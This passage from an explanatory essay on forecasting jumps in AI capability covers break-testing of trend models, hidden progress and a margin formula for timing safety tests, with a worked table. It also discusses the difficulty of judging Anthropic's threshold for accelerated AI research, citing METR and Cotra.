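A forecast is more useful if it gives a probability for each of several dates, as the table above does, and names the measure and the success rate so that others can score it later. A single date encourages people to treat everything before it as safe, and it can't show that a jump next month is unlikely but possible.

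Forecasters should also test for breaks by comparing at least four models of the trend: no change, a jump, a new slope, or both a jump and a new slope. With few data points, adding a break that can fall anywhere will usually improve the fit, so forecasters should judge each model by how well it predicts later data, as Epoch AI did. Tracking AI models of one size class, including unreleased ones, helps to distinguish a faster pace from the arrival of a larger model.

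Hidden progress can give some warning of a jump when the main score is stuck at zero. Testers can look for it by giving partial credit, using experts' solutions, or running thousands of attempts to see whether the success rate has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand. Finding no hidden progress is still weak evidence that no jump is coming, because testers may not know which steps an ability requires.

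Safety tests need a margin, because a model may improve between tests and a company needs time to respond to a worrying result. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, the margin should be at least

margin = J + (I + R)/D

where J is the largest plausible jump, I is the interval between tests, R is the time needed to respond, and D is the shortest plausible doubling time. Suppose a company wants protections in place before its models reach 167 hours.

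| Months between tests | Months to respond | Doubling time | Largest jump | Prepare when the horizon reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.6 months | None | 64 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 months | None | 24 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 months | Fourfold | 6 hours |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 months | Fourfold | 19 hours |

Public models, at 27 hours, have already passed the last three of these levels. Testing more often reduces the part of the margin that comes from steady progress, but not the part that comes from a jump. Even with continuous tests and an instant response, the company would have to be ready at 42 hours. The largest jump so far is a poor guide to the largest plausible one, because the record is short and may not include rare jumps.

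Limits on the rate of progress are harder to enforce than limits on its level. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra summarises this as a doubling, plausibly caused by AI, of the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. On the trend that dprkay reads from METR's chart, Anthropic's index is rising by about 29 points a year. A doubling to that rate would start from about 15 points a year. After three months, the two trends would be 3.5 points apart, while what appear to be versions of the same model differ by about 1.6 points. A company could therefore double its pace months before its index showed this clearly.

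This has already made it difficult to say when Anthropic crossed a threshold. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thinks it already has. The index can't settle this, because its estimated speed-up is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A cautious company would start preparing once a doubling was plausible, without waiting for enough data to confirm it.
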